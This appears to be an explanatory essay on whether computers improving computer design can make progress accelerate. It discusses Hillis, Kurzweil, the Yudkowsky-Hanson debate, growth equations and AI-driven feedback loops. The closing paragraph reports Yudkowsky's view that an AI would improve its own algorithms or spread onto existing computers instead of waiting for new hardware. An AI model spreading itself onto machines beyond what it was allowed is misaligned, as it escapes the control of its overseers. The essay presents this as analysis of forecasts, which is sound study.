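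Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines, a supercomputer company, because the computer he had designed at MIT would take hundreds of people and tens of millions of dollars to build. People had to divide such a machine into parts and agree in advance on how the parts would connect. Hillis hoped to avoid this by evolving programs instead. A computer generated random programs, kept the 10% that did best at a task such as sorting, combined them and repeated the process. Each generation took a few milliseconds.

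This removes much of the human work, though someone still has to define the task and test the result. Hillis could not explain how his evolved sorting program worked. He argued that people who would be nervous about an aircraft flown by such a program already trust human pilots, whose brains nobody designed or fully understands. But passengers can judge pilots by their record, which a new chip doesn't have, and a rare error in the Pentium got past ordinary testing.

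Ray Kurzweil argued more specifically, in an article published by Edge, that designing computers had become much faster. Fifty years earlier, he wrote, engineers had designed them with pencil and paper, but now they chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. The speedup is surely real for a design of fixed size, but Intel's processors kept growing, and new ones did not come out at shorter intervals.

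Kurzweil's basic model, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, is the growth equation with knowledge as *A*, φ equal to 1 and no term for labour, so it gives ordinary exponential growth. Because the loop alone doesn't produce acceleration, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing and assumes that these also grow exponentially. The growth rate of knowledge then rises with the resources.

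Even with the extra resources, the result depends on φ. If φ is 0.8 and resources grow by 6% a year, knowledge growth settles at a steady 30% a year (6 ÷ 0.2) and doesn't accelerate. Kurzweil considers a φ of 1 conservative because independent innovations, such as CMOS and pipelining, multiply each other's effects. That is a good reason to expect a new idea to be worth more in a more advanced computer, but the next idea could still take more work to find.

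Kurzweil does not expect a true singularity, because infinite knowledge seems implausible in a finite world. He suggests an extra term that makes growth faster than exponential without reaching infinity on any particular date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, such growth is mathematically possible, but a small amount of duplicated research, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could easily rule it out.

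Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he was writing. In a later article, *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he reports a 75-quadrillion-fold rise in calculations per dollar since 1939 and cites using one chip to design a better one as an example of the feedback behind it. Over 85 years, that is an average doubling time of about 18 months. But rising investment could have produced the same trend, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of that feedback.

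### Would old computers have slowed Intel down?

In the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to isolate it. He compared a weak loop to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The bond raises this person's income once, but the income would grow exponentially only if the person kept reinvesting the interest.

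Yudkowsky then imagined giving Intel's engineers only computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that Moore's law would hardly change, with a doubling taking perhaps 19 or 17 months instead of 18. He thought computing power did not limit Intel's research, because the company probably spent much less on computers than on salaries and factories. He added that he had never worked there and invited corrections.

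Some readers objected that Intel could not simulate modern chips on such old machines. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about 100 times as fast in ten years, so a simulation that takes ten hours on a new machine would take six weeks on a ten-year-old one. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old computers together for a small part of its income.

A reader named Jed, who said he had worked at Intel, disagreed. He said that simulations limited how closely engineers could tune a chip, and that few people could write software that ran well on many processors. He thought design cycles would speed up almost in proportion to computing power, so computers from ten years in the future might make them hundreds of times faster. In reality, he wrote, cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which matches the running-time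 table for *a* = 1.

Jed's estimate leaves too little time for human work. In the 20-month project above, computers 100 times as fast shorten the schedule by a factor of 4.8. Shortening it by a factor of 50 would require human work to take up only about 1% of the original schedule. He and Yudkowsky disagreed less about Moore's law than it seemed, because Jed cautiously assumed that extra computing would not speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which limited the number of transistors on a chip. He thought Intel would have used the extra computing to try more radical designs. Yudkowsky said he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulations.

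Yudkowsky was answering another reader, Tim Tyler, who argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler added that Intel's chips help people elsewhere write the software that Intel uses. His account of the loop is fair, and it explains why a test inside one company could miss some of the benefit. But past growth already includes all that help, which alone is no reason to expect faster growth.

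### Hanson's thousands of small insights

Yudkowsky's essay was part of a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson agreed that tools help improve other tools, often in cycles, and that this contributes to growth. But he argued that bursts of rapid mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

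Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team invented the mouse and, in 1968, demonstrated video conferencing and linked text. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

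In the growth equation, *L* represents Hanson's community. If φ is below 1, a small team with excellent tools will slow down unless more people join. The history of chip design fits this well, since Intel relied on Berkeley's placement program and IBM's mainframe as well as its own programmers. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not speed up his engineering enough to sustain the next round of improvements. Yudkowsky therefore agrees with Hanson about what happened, but his reply does not settle what a stronger feedback loop would do.

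Hanson's other objection was about the word "recursive". He wrote that a loop in which each factor helps the next doesn't necessarily make growth accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model left out things that even simple economic models include. The first point holds in the equation for every φ between 0 and 1. Yudkowsky accepted that many loops would fizzle out, but said he meant the narrower case where the people or programs doing the research improve along with its results.

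### When AI supplies the labour

Yudkowsky imagined chip researchers as software running on the chips they design. If researchers of constant speed double the speed of chips every 18 months, the software researchers would take 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second because they then run twice as fast, and four and a half for the third. The total approaches 36 months but never exceeds it, however many doublings there are. He called the scenario unrealistic, but it shows how much changes when *L* is no longer a number of people.

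*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains how economists now model this for AI software. AI labour, *L*, equals the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI programs, *A*, so *L* rises with *A*. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their output, because some duplicate each other's work, so the equation uses L^λ, where λ is at most 1. If computing power stays fixed, the exponent on *A* becomes φ + λ instead of φ.

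Suppose capability has grown by 30% a year and labour by 6%, as before, but λ is 0.5. Past growth then implies that φ is 0.9, so φ + λ is 1.4 and growth would accelerate if AI did all the research. In this version of the equation, the exponent φ + λ is above 1 whenever capability has grown faster than labour, even if the same history suggests diminishing returns to human research.

Yudkowsky (2013) makes much the same argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He notes that Intel's research effort grew exponentially but that the power of its processors grew faster. He argues that any reasonable account of that history should predict faster progress once the researchers themselves run on computers. He recalls asking Kurzweil a similar question, and Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became more intelligent. That would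 require φ + λ to stay at exactly 1, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why it should.

Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argued in a blog post that designing machines may be like chess, where extra computing power brings ever smaller gains. If the rate of progress rose only with the logarithm of capability, capability would grow barely faster than a straight line. The history of chips so far is evidence against returns that poor. With φ near 0, capability would have grown little faster than research effort, but chip density grew much faster.

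The bigger difficulty for chip design is that better design tools do not increase AI labour in the same proportion. If doubling *A* produces chips that do only 10% more AI work for the same money, the exponent in the example with λ = 0.5 is about 0.97, and growth gradually slows. The result also assumes that AI does all the work. If people still have to approve designs or decide what to build, the project can't take less time than those steps.

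In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology or helps produce more chips. They argue that the loops involving chips could drive accelerating progress even if the software loop never took off or soon levelled out. To the objection that hardware is slow, they reply that this acceleration would start more gradually but could still become very fast. Their chip technology loop includes manufacturing methods as well as design, so it avoids some of the weakness of a loop that improves only design tools.

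How fast progress could become depends on how long each generation of improvement takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if that time stays fixed, capability can't become infinite by a finite date (a singularity), however large each improvement is. For example, if each generation takes a year and successive ones multiply capability by 2, 4 and 8, capability grows 64-fold in three years and the growth rate rises, but capability is still finite on any given date. When a generation requires new chips, it takes at least as long as manufacturing them.

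Yudkowsky argues that if physical steps were slow, investment would flow to whatever was holding up progress. He also notes that most laboratories close overnight, which suggests that researchers' fatigue limits progress more than the availability of equipment does. But he no longer expects Moore's law to matter much in an intelligence explosion. He thinks an AI would improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers rather than wait for a factory to make better ones.
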